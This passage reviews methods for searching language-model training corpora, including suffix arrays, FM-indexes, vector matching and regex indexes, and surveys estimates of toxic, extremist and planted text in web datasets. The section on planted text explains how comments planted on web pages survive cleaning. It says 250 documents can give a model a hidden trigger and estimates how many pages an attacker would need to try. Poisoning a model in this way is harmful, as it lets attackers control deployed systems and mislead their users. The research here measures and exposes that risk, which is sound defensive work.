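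Every phrase in a text is the beginning of some suffix, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. In "banana", for example, the two suffixes that begin with "ana" are "ana" and "anana", and they are neighbours in the sorted list. To find them, the program opens the list in the middle, checks whether "ana" comes before or after that point, and discards the other half. Repeating this finds the first match, and a similar search finds the last. With a trillion suffixes, each search takes about 40 steps, because halving a trillion 40 times leaves less than one. The program calculates the number of matches from the positions of the first and last, so counting a phrase with a million copies takes no longer than counting one with two.

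The best-known search engine of this kind for training data is infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024. It works on tokens and finds phrases of any length, usually within milliseconds. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) explain in *InfiniSearch* that it can also combine searches with AND and OR and limit the distance between terms. They built their own system on these operators, although Altemir Marinas and colleagues write that infini-gram has none. A search for "plumbers" AND ("idiots" OR "crooks") within ten tokens would find many insults to plumbers without the user having to guess the exact wording.

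But infini-gram matches exact tokens, so a search has to list "Idiot" and "idiot" separately. The token boundaries in the query and the text also have to match. A tokeniser may store "crap" as one token but split "scraped" into pieces that don't include it, so a search for "crap" would miss "scraped". This avoids a false match, but for the same reason a search for part of a respelled word can fail.

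A suffix array takes up a lot of space. For texts of up to a trillion characters, each starting position takes five bytes to store. Plain English text uses about one byte per character, so an array with an entry for every character is about five times as large as the text, or six times if the text is included. This is probably where *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets its figure of six for infini-gram. An array with one entry per token is much smaller. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured size of 9.9 TB for an infini-gram index of 6.7 TB of text, so the index is about 1.5 times as large as the text, not counting the text itself.

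### The FM-index

Infini-gram mini saves space by discarding most of the suffix array and working out the missing parts during a search. It uses an FM-index, a structure that Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini published in 2000 and that biologists often use to search genomes.

The FM-index uses the Burrows–Wheeler transform. To apply it to "banana", we add a "$" to mark the end of the text and treat "$" as coming before every letter. We then sort the suffixes as before and write next to each one the character just before it in the text. The full text has nothing before it, so it gets the "$".

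| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | a |
| 2 | a$ | n |
| 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | na$ | a |
| 7 | nana$ | a |

The right-hand column, "annb$aa", is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of "banana". The first "n" in this column is the same occurrence in the text as the "n" that begins the first row starting with "n". The second "n" corresponds to the second such row in the same way, and so on for every character. This lets us jump from any row to the row for the suffix that is one letter longer.

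This makes it possible to search for "ana" from its last letter to its first:

1. The last letter is "a". Rows 2 to 4 start with "a".
2. The letter before it should be "n". The column has "n", "n" and "b" in rows 2 to 4, so two of the three fit. They are the first and second "n" in the column, which lead to the first and second rows that start with "n", rows 6 and 7.
3. The letter before that should be "a". Rows 6 and 7 both have an "a" in the column. Counting from the top, these are the second and third "a", which lead to the second and third rows that start with "a", rows 3 and 4.

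Two rows are left, so "banana" contains "ana" twice.

The program calculates each new range of rows from two counts. Let *C*(*x*) be the number of characters in the text that come before *x* in the alphabet, and let *r*(*x*, *i*) be the number of times *x* occurs in the first *i* rows of the column. If the current matches are in rows *s* to *e*, the matches after adding the letter *x* in front are in rows *C*(*x*) + *r*(*x*, *s* − 1) + 1 to *C*(*x*) + *r*(*x*, *e*). In step 2, *C*(n) is 5, because one "$", three a's and one "b" come before "n". No "n" occurs in row 1 and two occur in rows 1 to 4, so the new range runs from 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 to 5 + 2 = 7. Each letter of the search phrase takes one calculation, however long the text is.

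We now know how many matches there are but not where they are, because the FM-index stores only some of the starting positions. Suppose it stores only the one for row 5, which starts at letter 1. To locate the match in row 4, the program finds "b" in that row of the column and jumps to the only row that starts with "b", which is row 5. Each jump moves back one letter in the text, so the match starts at letter 2. The match in row 3 takes three jumps (to rows 7, 4 and 5), so it starts at letter 4.

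Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd starting position and a smaller table for the reverse lookup, from position to row. It doesn't store the original text, since the same backward jumps can reproduce it letter by letter. The column compresses to about 26% of the size of the corpus, and the complete index comes to 44%.

Xu and colleagues compare the size of their index with those of three earlier systems. WIMBD's Elasticsearch index is about twice the size of its text, and they put infini-gram's at six times. The third is based on a suffix automaton, a graph whose paths spell out every string in the text, and is 29 times the size of the text. Their own index of 46 TB of text takes up 20 TB, whereas at these ratios the others would take up about 90, 270 and 1,300 TB.

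Their 46 TB consists of The Pile, a 17 TB web corpus called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl releases from early 2025. Indexing it took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 TB of memory. The text was in 75 parts, so 75 machines could have finished in 19 hours. The team wrote parallel versions of steps that the best existing software did one at a time. This reduced the time for an 8.7 GB test file from 97 minutes to five and a half. Repetitive text still takes longer. A part of The Pile took 15.7 hours, compared with 12.1 for a slightly larger part of DCLM-baseline. The team attributes this to duplicates, which make up more than 60% of The Pile's documents. When two suffixes begin with the same long passage, the program has to read past it in both to determine their order.

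Searches are slower than with a full suffix array because the backward jumps read from scattered places on the disk. Counting a ten-character phrase takes at most about 0.4 seconds on any of the corpora. Counting a 1,000-character phrase takes 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline, and reproducing 3,000 characters of text around a match takes 4.5 seconds. By comparison, Infini-gram can fetch a document in milliseconds.

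Searching for two terms near each other is also impractical, because the program would have to locate every match for both. The search is still exact and case-sensitive. But infini-gram mini works on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so token boundaries don't matter and a search for "crap" finds "scraped".

If we only need to know whether a phrase occurs anywhere in the corpus, a Bloom filter takes up even less space. It is a long row of bits, all initially 0. For each phrase in the corpus, a hash function picks a few bits to set to 1. If any of the bits for a search phrase is still 0, the phrase is definitely absent. If all of them are 1, it is probably present, though other phrases may have set the same bits. As Altemir Marinas and colleagues point out, a Bloom filter can't give the number of matches or the documents that contain them, so nobody can check whether an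 apparent insult was a quotation.

### Searching for similar wording

None of these exact indexes can match a search for "complete idiot" to "total moron". Yoneda and colleagues built SoftMatcha 2 to find such matches by combining a suffix array with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that software learns from the contexts in which a word occurs, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Replacing each word of the search phrase with every similar word and looking up all the combinations would take too many searches. If each word has 20 alternatives, a five-word phrase has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations.

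Almost none of these combinations occur in the corpus, and SoftMatcha 2 avoids building most of them. Suppose that we search for "olympics gold medal", the example in the paper:

1. The program lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that the corpus doesn't contain.
2. It extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", and uses the suffix array to drop the pairs that never occur.
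3. It extends the surviving pairs with words similar to "medal" and checks again.

If "paralympics bronze" never appeared in the corpus, the program would never try "paralympics bronze medal" or any other phrase that starts that way. The program also keeps a list of common two- and three-word combinations in memory, and once a phrase has 50 or fewer matches, it reads them all. With all three methods, each extra word multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.17 without them. Five extra words therefore multiply it by about 64 rather than 3,700.

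SoftMatcha 2 also makes each lookup faster. Searching a suffix array on disk requires many jumps back and forth, each about a thousand times slower than reading from memory. SoftMatcha 2 keeps a thinned-out copy of this sorted list in memory, like the guide words at the top of a dictionary page, so it can go directly to the right part of the disk and read it once.

On FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token selection of educational pages, 95% of exact searches took no more than 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 for infini-gram. When searches allowed similar wording, 95% took no more than 278 milliseconds, or 434 when the team used real search-engine queries instead of ones written by a language model. The index for the 6.7 TB corpus takes up 21.6 TB, including the text. It took 54 hours to build, slightly less than infini-gram's.

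How similar two phrases are depends mostly on their worst-matching pair of words. If *cᵢ* is the similarity of the *i*-th pair, the score is

1 − log_β(1 + Σᵢ (β^(1 − *cᵢ*) − 1)), where β = 10,000.

For example, the similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals". The phrases "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, just below the lower of those two values. A phrase with one very different word therefore gets a low score even if all the others match. The program also lowers the score for added or missing words, though only slightly for words like "the".

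SoftMatcha 2 can rank a phrase with a different meaning above one with the same meaning. Its fourth-best result for "olympics gold medalist" was "olympics silver medalist", ahead of "olympic gold medallist". This could be a serious problem when searching for abuse, because opposites such as "love" and "hate" often occur in similar contexts. SoftMatcha 2 also compares one word with one word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It found the British spelling "medallist", but it needs a vector for each word, so it would probably miss a new respelling that has no vector, such as "1di0t".

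To see what exact search misses, Yoneda and colleagues looked for questions from seven AI tests in FineWeb-Edu. They split each question into overlapping runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the runs appeared in the corpus. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Allowing similar wording added 36, of which the team confirmed 29 by hand. Some differed from the corpus only by a comma, and others had different numbers in the same word problem. The gain is modest, but it may be larger for insults, which people have a reason to alter to get past filters, than for test questions, which tend to be copied from page to page almost unchanged.

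InfiniSearch, from November 2026, uses a language model to generate alternative search terms. In Ruckdeschel and colleagues' example, a user is looking for texts about "vicarious trauma". The model generates "secondary traumatic stress" and "compassion fatigue", neither of which a word-by-word comparison would find. The program looks up these terms in infini-gram. A small model then narrows the results to the 1,000 most similar documents, and another model ranks the best 100.

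The team tested the suggestions on 301 questions whose relevant documents were already known. The key terms from the questions alone matched 70% of the relevant documents, and adding the suggestions raised this to 85%. But the suggestions also matched 3.8 million documents per question, of which only about 200 were relevant. The program therefore looks mainly for documents that contain two of the terms. This misses many relevant documents, since 38% of those the suggestions could reach contain only one term.

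InfiniSearch placed 39% of the relevant documents in its top 1,000 results, and an ordinary inverted index with the same suggestions placed 38%. InfiniSearch did better in the top 100, with 22% against 12%. A typical InfiniSearch search took 33 seconds, not counting the time for the language model, while the inverted index took 0.4 seconds. Ruckdeschel and colleagues argue that conventional search engines don't scale to training corpora, and they demonstrated InfiniSearch on 4.6 trillion tokens. Their argument seems too strong, because the Apertus index holds 8.6 trillion tokens in Elasticsearch.

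### Regular expressions

Grep, a program that searches files with regular expressions, first came out in 1973 (Marti, *Fast regex search*). It reads every file from beginning to end. An index of exact phrases can't easily replace it, because the index is a sorted list, which is useful only to someone who knows how the phrase begins.

Some regular expressions match so few strings that we can list them. For example, `\ball (plumbers|bakers) are (idiots|crooks)\b` matches four strings, and a suffix array can find every occurrence of them in a few milliseconds. But the pattern for IP addresses matches billions of strings, and the pattern for email addresses matches infinitely many, since it allows any number of characters before the "@".

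An index can still help by ruling out documents that can't possibly match. Zhang, Deep and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *An Evaluation of N-Gram Selection Strategies for Regular Expression Indexing*. The index lists the documents that contain each short run of characters, often three (a trigram). Take the pattern `(plumbers|bakers) are (all )?idiots`, in which "all" is optional:

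1. The program picks out the fixed parts: "plumbers" or "bakers", then " are ", then "idiots".
2. It splits these into trigrams. "Idiots" becomes "idi", "dio", "iot" and "ots".
3. It looks up the lists and combines them. A document must contain all the trigrams of "plumbers" or all those of "bakers", and also all those of " are " and "idiots".
4. It runs the full regular expression on the documents that are left.

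The last step is necessary because the trigrams can come from different words. The sentence "The bakers are listening to a ridiculous radio play about riots" contains every trigram the pattern requires, but it contains no insult. The method never misses a real match, though, because every real match contains the trigrams.

How much time a trigram index saves depends on the pattern. A rare fixed part such as "plumbers" rules out nearly the entire corpus, but a part found on almost every page hardly narrows the search. The index doesn't help with IP addresses or email addresses, two of the most useful patterns for privacy work. Their only fixed parts are single characters, the dot and the "@", so the program must scan everything.

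An index of every possible run of characters would be huge, so researchers have developed methods for choosing which runs to index. One method, FREE, keeps only runs that occur in fewer than a set share of documents, such as 10%. If "pdf" is already rare enough, FREE doesn't also store "pdfg". Another method, BEST, also bases its selection on the patterns people plan to search for. Zhang and colleagues found that FREE built its index in 92% less time than BEST, with searches only 1.2% slower, and that BEST became too slow on as little as 10 GB of text. The database Postgres indexes all trigrams (runs of three characters) instead of selecting among them.

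Their largest collection of web pages was 47 GB, far smaller than a modern training corpus. Larger indexes of this kind exist for computer code. *Regular Expression Indexing for Log Analysis* (Zhang, Deep and colleagues, 2025) cites GitHub's code search, which covers 15.5 billion documents and 115 TB. GitHub indexes runs of characters that vary in length, with a minimum of two.

That second paper also presents REI, a much smaller index for logs, the records that computer systems keep of their activity. REI chooses a few dozen pairs of adjacent characters that are common in the search patterns, and gives each line one bit per pair, which is 1 if the line contains that pair and 0 if it doesn't. If the bit for "id" is 0, the line can't contain "idiot", so the program skips it. Searches ran up to 14 times faster than with a leading method that uses no index, and the bits took up 2.1% extra space.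 REI probably wouldn't work as well for web pages. Most log lines have fewer than 100 characters, but a page with hundreds of words contains nearly every common pair of letters, so almost all its bits would be 1.

### How the methods compare

The times below come from different machines and different amounts of text, so they give only a rough idea of speed. Index sizes are relative to the size of the text.

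| Method | Index size | Speed | Respellings | Paraphrase | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scan (WIMBD) | None | 25 minutes to 3¼ hours for C4 | If the list or pattern covers them | No | Yes |
| Inverted index (Elasticsearch) | 0.6 to 2 times | Under 0.2 seconds; fuzzy 1 to 3.5 seconds | Yes, with fuzzy search | No | Only within single words |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 1.5 times by token, 6 times by byte | About 0.01 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens | Only if listed | No | Only if short enough to list |
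| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 0.44 times | 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase, up to 4.5 to fetch text | Only if listed | No | Only if short enough to list |
| Word vectors (SoftMatcha 2) | 3.2 times, with the text | 0.3 seconds on 1.4 trillion tokens | Only known spellings | Word by word | No |
| Model suggestions (InfiniSearch) | Same index as infini-gram | About 33 seconds | If the model suggests them | Yes | No |
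| Bit index with regular expressions (REI) | 0.02 times, for logs | Up to 14 times faster than without an index | If the pattern covers them | No | Yes |

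## What toxic material have searches found, and how much of it?

Most estimates put the share of toxic pages in English web text between 2% and 6%. They agree partly by chance, since some researchers counted pornography, some insults, and some both.

Mendu and colleagues covered the most kinds of material. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label every page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. For example, a charity's page on helping a suicidal friend is topical, while a page that romanticises suicide is toxic. The model had the most trouble with news reports, because they often repeat hateful statements without endorsing them.

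These results are percentages of pages. A page can be toxic in several ways, so the category percentages can add up to more than the total.

| Kind of harm | Common Crawl, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, toxic | C4, topical | FineWeb, toxic | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
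| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

In C4 and FineWeb, about ten pages discuss hate or violence for every page that promotes it. Deleting all pages on these subjects would therefore remove mostly news and history.

FineWeb is a cleaned corpus, but by this count it is almost as toxic as the raw crawl. Cleaning reduced the share of sexual pages from 2.2% to 0.9%, but the share of self-harm pages rose. That share can rise even if no self-harm pages are added. Mendu and colleagues also sorted the pages by subject and found more shopping sites in Common Crawl and more news, health and law in the two cleaned corpora. If a filter removes many shopping pages, articles of every sort, including harmful ones, make up more of what remains.

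### Sexual text and pornographic spam

More than half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual. They come from sources such as video sites, escort listings and celebrity fan sites, and most are plainly pornographic. In C4 and FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues more often found racy descriptions that sexualise people.

Luccioni and Viviano (*What's in the Box?*, 2021) searched for sexually explicit pages with a list of terms taken from adult websites. They sampled 1% of the files in the late-2020 Common Crawl release, which held 2.6 billion pages. After filtering by language, they had 5.8 million pages. Of these, 2.36% contained at least one term, 1.36% three or more, and 0.73% ten or more.

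Pornographic spam is often a string of unconnected words rather than sentences. One passage that the pair quote consists of a sexual adjective, an insult for a woman, the word "Asian" and another insult. Spammers write such text hoping that search engines will match it to whatever people type.

The spam is fairly easy to remove because it lacks grammar. Many cleaning pipelines calculate a page's perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts the words on the page. Luccioni and Viviano ranked their pages by perplexity and split them into thirds. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the third with the highest perplexity and 0.08% of the third with the lowest.

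Another common method is to block known addresses. UT1, a blocklist that a French university maintains, labels 3.5 million domains as adult. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus for minority languages, uses UT1 only to label pages and leaves deletion to users, mainly because the list also includes harmless sites.

### Slurs and hate speech

Perplexity is little help against hate speech, much of which is fluent. One of the detectors that Luccioni and Viviano tried flagged 5.77% of the best third of their pages and 5.66% of the worst. They ran three detectors over the whole sample:

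- Delimit, a neural network trained on posts from Twitter and Reddit, flagged 5.24% of pages.
- HateSonar, a simpler classifier trained on Twitter and web forums, flagged 4.02%.
- A list of terms from Hatebase flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The totals are similar, but the detectors flagged different material. The list mostly picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and many of Delimit's pages were pornography that mentions violence against an ethnic group. The list's figure also depends heavily on the three-match rule, which the pair adopted because single matches are often wrong. Requiring only one match would have raised it to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%.

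All three figures are at least 20 times the 0.2% of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled as toxic for hate and violence. GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages that experts had labelled as toxic in this category, but correcting for that would raise 0.2% only to about 0.3%. Adding the topical pages brings the total to only 1.4%. Most of what the older detectors flagged probably did not promote hatred, though it may well have been unpleasant.

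Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used a broader definition. They scored documents with Perspective API, which covers rude and disrespectful text as well as hate, and counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. By this measure, 2.1% of the eight million documents in OpenWebText were toxic. Three of the researchers checked the scores by judging 100 of the documents, and their judgments matched Perspective's 88% of the time.

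WebText, the OpenAI corpus that OpenWebText imitates, scored 4.3%. This is surprising, because OpenAI had excluded links posted in a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities. The two corpora share only about 29% of their documents and cover somewhat different periods, so the difference in scores may come from the posts each happened to draw on.

### Harassment in forums and chat logs

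A forum can affect a corpus even if the corpus contains none of its posts. Reddit users' links, for example, determined what went into OpenWebText. Reddit has since banned some communities for abuse and quarantined others, which means that people must ask to see them. Gehman and colleagues found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, came from links in such communities. (Luccioni and Viviano cite this as a finding about Common Crawl, which it isn't.)

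GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 pages that users had posted to r/The_Donald, a quarantined community, and 4,000 posted to r/WhiteRights, a banned one. Pages posted to banned and quarantined communities were more toxic than pages posted elsewhere. One such page, with a toxicity score of 0.84, mocks a politician's wife for her accent, calls her stupid and demands her deportation. But members of these communities also link to ordinary news, so the 3% figure does not measure the share of pages that are abusive.

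Forum posts also enter corpora directly. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) found five documents from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassing people, in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma. At that rate, Dolma's roughly five billion documents other than computer code would include about 125,000 from the forum. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five documents, and some of the threads may be harmless.

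The same sample contained two documents from an archive of leaked chats among extremists on Discord, a chat service. Investigative journalists had published the chats to expose the people in them, but the crawler copied the archive like any other website, so the chats became training data.

Some forum threads had also lost the breaks between posts, so several people's messages looked like one author's text. If one person posts an insult and the next objects to it, a model trained on the thread can't easily learn that they disagree.

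How much abuse a forum contributes depends on which discussions the crawler reaches. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) labelled posts from Reddit itself, using Perspective's definition of toxicity but a different detector. In communities that exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, 30% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, two-thirds of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

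### Extremist and conspiracy text

Nikolaev and Mattheis were mainly looking for extremism, which is difficult to define. They tried three definitions. The British government's definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn democracy. The researcher J. M. Berger defines it as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's definition lists traits such as intolerance, authoritarianism and a preference for violence over persuasion.

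The search had three steps:

1. Four language models read the 200,000 documents and applied each definition.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every document that they flagged.
3. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that passed both checks, ten for each definition.

Ten of the 30 texts were extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that openly called for violence, and one was left-wing. Another six were hate speech without an extremist ideology. The rest included four news reports, four local political texts that Mattheis couldn't judge without knowing the context, and a text meant to make extreme ideas seem normal.

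One of the right-wing texts promotes its author's book, which presents South Africa after apartheid as a warning against forcing radical change on a stable society. The text's opening has no slurs or threats, so a word list would probably miss it. None of the 30 texts was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because platforms remove material from banned terrorist groups more strictly. Another possible reason is that Dolma is an English corpus.

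About 200 of the 200,000 documents passed both automatic checks, and roughly half of the 30 that Mattheis read were extremist or hateful. This suggests a rate of about one in 2,000. At that rate Dolma would contain 2.5 million such documents, but the pair mention only "hundreds of thousands", to allow for a tenfold overcount. They describe the rate as a lower bound, because nobody rechecked the documents that the models had rejected. It could still be too high, because with only 30 texts read, the true share among the documents that passed could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

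Conspiracy theories overlap with this material. In the table above, they fall under ideological harm, which also covers health misinformation and political radicalisation and accounts for 0.2% to 0.6% of pages. One page that Gehman and colleagues traced to r/WhiteRights accuses the "lying" press of being against white people. They also found that at least 272,000 documents that appear in both OpenWebText and WebText came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic pages, though the correlation between reliability and toxicity was moderate (−0.35).

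### Instructions for self-harm or crime

Harmful instructions can appear on websites about unrelated subjects. One of Mendu and colleagues' examples for self-harm is an article on a soundproofing website about how to hide vomiting from other people. A blocklist of harmful sites would probably not include that website. Their example for illegal activity is a guide to buying drugs, which is easier to block because it is on a site devoted to that purpose.

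Of the toxic pages about self-harm, 91% concerned extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Of the toxic pages about illegal activity, 47% concerned smuggling and 33% concerned hacking.

The self-harm figures are probably too high, and some of FineWeb's 1.6% may be ordinary diet advice. Self-harm is the only category in FineWeb in which GPT-4o classified more pages as toxic than as topical. Mendu and colleagues tested the prompt on pages that experts had labelled. Of the pages GPT-4o classified as toxic for self-harm, only 59% had that label from the experts, compared with 89% for sexual content. The test set had only 12 toxic self-harm pages, so the 59% is uncertain.

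### Planted text

Some people put text on the web so that language models will learn from it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl has around two billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002% of one. The share could be much larger among pages on a narrow subject, such as a particular battle in Ukraine.

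The evidence on the Pravda network supports the claim that its pages are in Common Crawl's archive. It doesn't establish DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data, because developers filter the archive before training. An address in the archive also doesn't prove that the page's text is there. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media, loads its articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. DFRLab opened several of the archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text.

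Opponents of AI also plant text. Some website owners use a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless series of automatically generated pages. Others use Poison Fountain, a service that supplies code and articles with deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collected the addresses of such tools from Reddit and looked them up in Common Crawl. For the first half of 2026, they found 564 different documents from three addresses. Nearly all the documents came from tarpits.

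They then searched the part of FineWeb that comes from two 2025 crawls for pages from one of these tarpits, Nepenthes, and found one page among more than 443 million documents. The page is nonsense, with a sentence about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter scored it as 98.5% likely to be English. One page is about what we should expect, because the crawl it came from had captured 34 Nepenthes pages, and 3% of archived Nepenthes pages survived when the team ran them through a copy of FineWeb's filters.

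The search could find only pages from a maze whose address the team already knew, so it doesn't measure how much planted text FineWeb contains in total. The text it found isn't toxic, and no list of slurs would have matched it.

Planting text doesn't require owning a website, because many sites let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They didn't post anything. Instead, they replaced real comments in copies of archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the usual cleaning steps:

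1. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. The program that extracts text from HTML kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters for form, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13% of all pages. In earlier experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The attacker may need to try more, because the first step counts every comment section as open, and some sites require a login or have moderators who delete spam. Graf and colleagues show that such an attack is feasible, but they didn't search for comments that somebody had planted.

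### Other languages and image captions

Most of these counts are for English, but *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examined two million passages from old books and newspapers in nine languages, including Polish and Latin. The language model Llama 3.1 rated each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice. A rating of 3 means that the text openly promotes hatred or calls for violence, and between 0% and 3% of the passages in each collection received it. These figures are rough, because the model tended to raise the score for any description of a violent event, and the team compared its ratings with human ones on only a handful of passages. Much of the text dates from the 18th and 19th centuries and may have little in common with the modern web in the same languages.

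More is known about state media in other languages. It shows how much a few publishers can matter when a language has little text online, though it isn't toxic as such and most of it isn't planted for language models. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the addresses of pages in FineWeb-2 with those of state-owned and public broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies. These outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The category ranges from the BBC to Russia's RT. In Māori, editorially independent public broadcasters supplied all the state-media pages, which make up 6.8% of the pages in that language.

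For Chinese, Li and colleagues put the share at only 0.2%. Searching for the text instead of the address gives a higher figure. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus with 189.5 million Chinese documents, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They compared five-word runs in these documents with runs in known state-media articles (described on their companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*). They counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2, which means sharing at least a fifth of their runs if the documents are equally long and never repeat a run.

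By this test, 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention plenums, the major meetings of the Communist Party's leadership, 24% matched. The gap between 0.2% and 1.64% comes partly from different corpora and lists of sources. But a search by address also misses copies of state-media articles on many other websites.

Image captions also contain toxic text. LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which developers use to train image models, take their captions from the descriptions attached to pictures in Common Crawl. Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported in 2023 that the rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B-en, the larger collection, than in LAION-400M. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 1% would become about 1.12%.

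### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Estimates of how much harmful text a corpus contains can depend heavily on the detector. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), a classifier rated each document in a corpus for harm, and 4.7% scored 3 or more after deduplication. The team then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate some of these documents. It lowered the score of 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4. Of 975 documents that the classifier had called severe, 61% were harmless, including safety data sheets, computer code and website ownership records. The true share of harmful documents must therefore be far below 4.7%.

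The table shows the main counts together:

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | 5.8 million Common Crawl pages | At least three Hatebase terms | 6.38% |
| Luccioni and Viviano | The same pages | At least three sexual terms | 1.36% |
| Gehman and colleagues | 8 million OpenWebText documents | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| Mendu and colleagues | 1 million FineWeb pages | Toxic in any of five ways, according to GPT-4o | 3.9% |
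| Arnett and colleagues | 2 million historical passages | Highest rating from Llama 3.1 | 0–3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | 200,000 Dolma documents | Extremism or hate, extrapolated from an expert's reading | 0.05% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Deduplicated documents | Classifier score of 3 or more | 4.7% |

The toxicity figures for FineWeb and Dolma in this table are not directly comparable, so the nearly 80-fold difference between them does not show how much more toxic FineWeb is. Nikolaev and Mattheis ignored pornography, drug markets and diet advice, which make up most of the toxic pages in FineWeb. Perspective would also give a different figure for FineWeb. It found only 51% of the toxic pages in the expert-labelled set of Mendu and colleagues, because its developers trained it mainly to recognise other kinds of harm.

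Two detectors can disagree widely even when they use the same definition on the same documents. When Nikolaev and Mattheis gave Berger's definition to two models, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 of their 200,000 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. Word lists and classifiers can differ even more.

The measured share of toxic text also depends on whether a study counts pages or sentences. If a corpus has ten pages of 100 sentences each, and one page contains a single abusive sentence, then 10% of the pages are toxic but only 0.1% of the sentences. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) counts by sentence. Its sample has 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters flagged, and another 257,210 from the same documents that no filter flagged. A count by page would treat all of these sentences as toxic.

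Counting tokens instead of documents gives yet another result, because long documents then count for more. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the documents that scored 3 or more contain 27.6 billion of the 1.15 trillion tokens that the classifier rated, or 2.4%, which is about half their share by documents. Part of the difference may come from repeated documents, which the team left out of the document count but kept in the corpus.

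Figures from the same study are safer to compare because they share a unit, a definition and a detector. Mendu and colleagues report toxic sexual content on 2.2% of Common Crawl pages and 0.5% of C4 pages, a difference too large to be sampling error. We would expect this difference, since most of the terms on C4's blocklist are sexual.

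## How often are matches wrong, and what do they miss?

A count of matches includes harmless text that fits the pattern and misses toxic text that doesn't. Most of the percentages above contain both errors in unknown amounts. Someone has to read some of the text to find out how large the errors are.

### Harmless text that matches

Altemir Marinas and colleagues published the top results for a few of their searches. For the German insult "halt die Fresse", the five best phrase matches in their part of FineWeb-2 were:

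- two pages, probably spam, made up of scraps from dictionaries, song titles and website menus
- a parody encyclopedia's entry on the phrase, in which it is the reply to various bits of small talk
- a collection of sayings, with a joke about what pupils say at different kinds of school
- a shop page for a mug with the phrase printed on it

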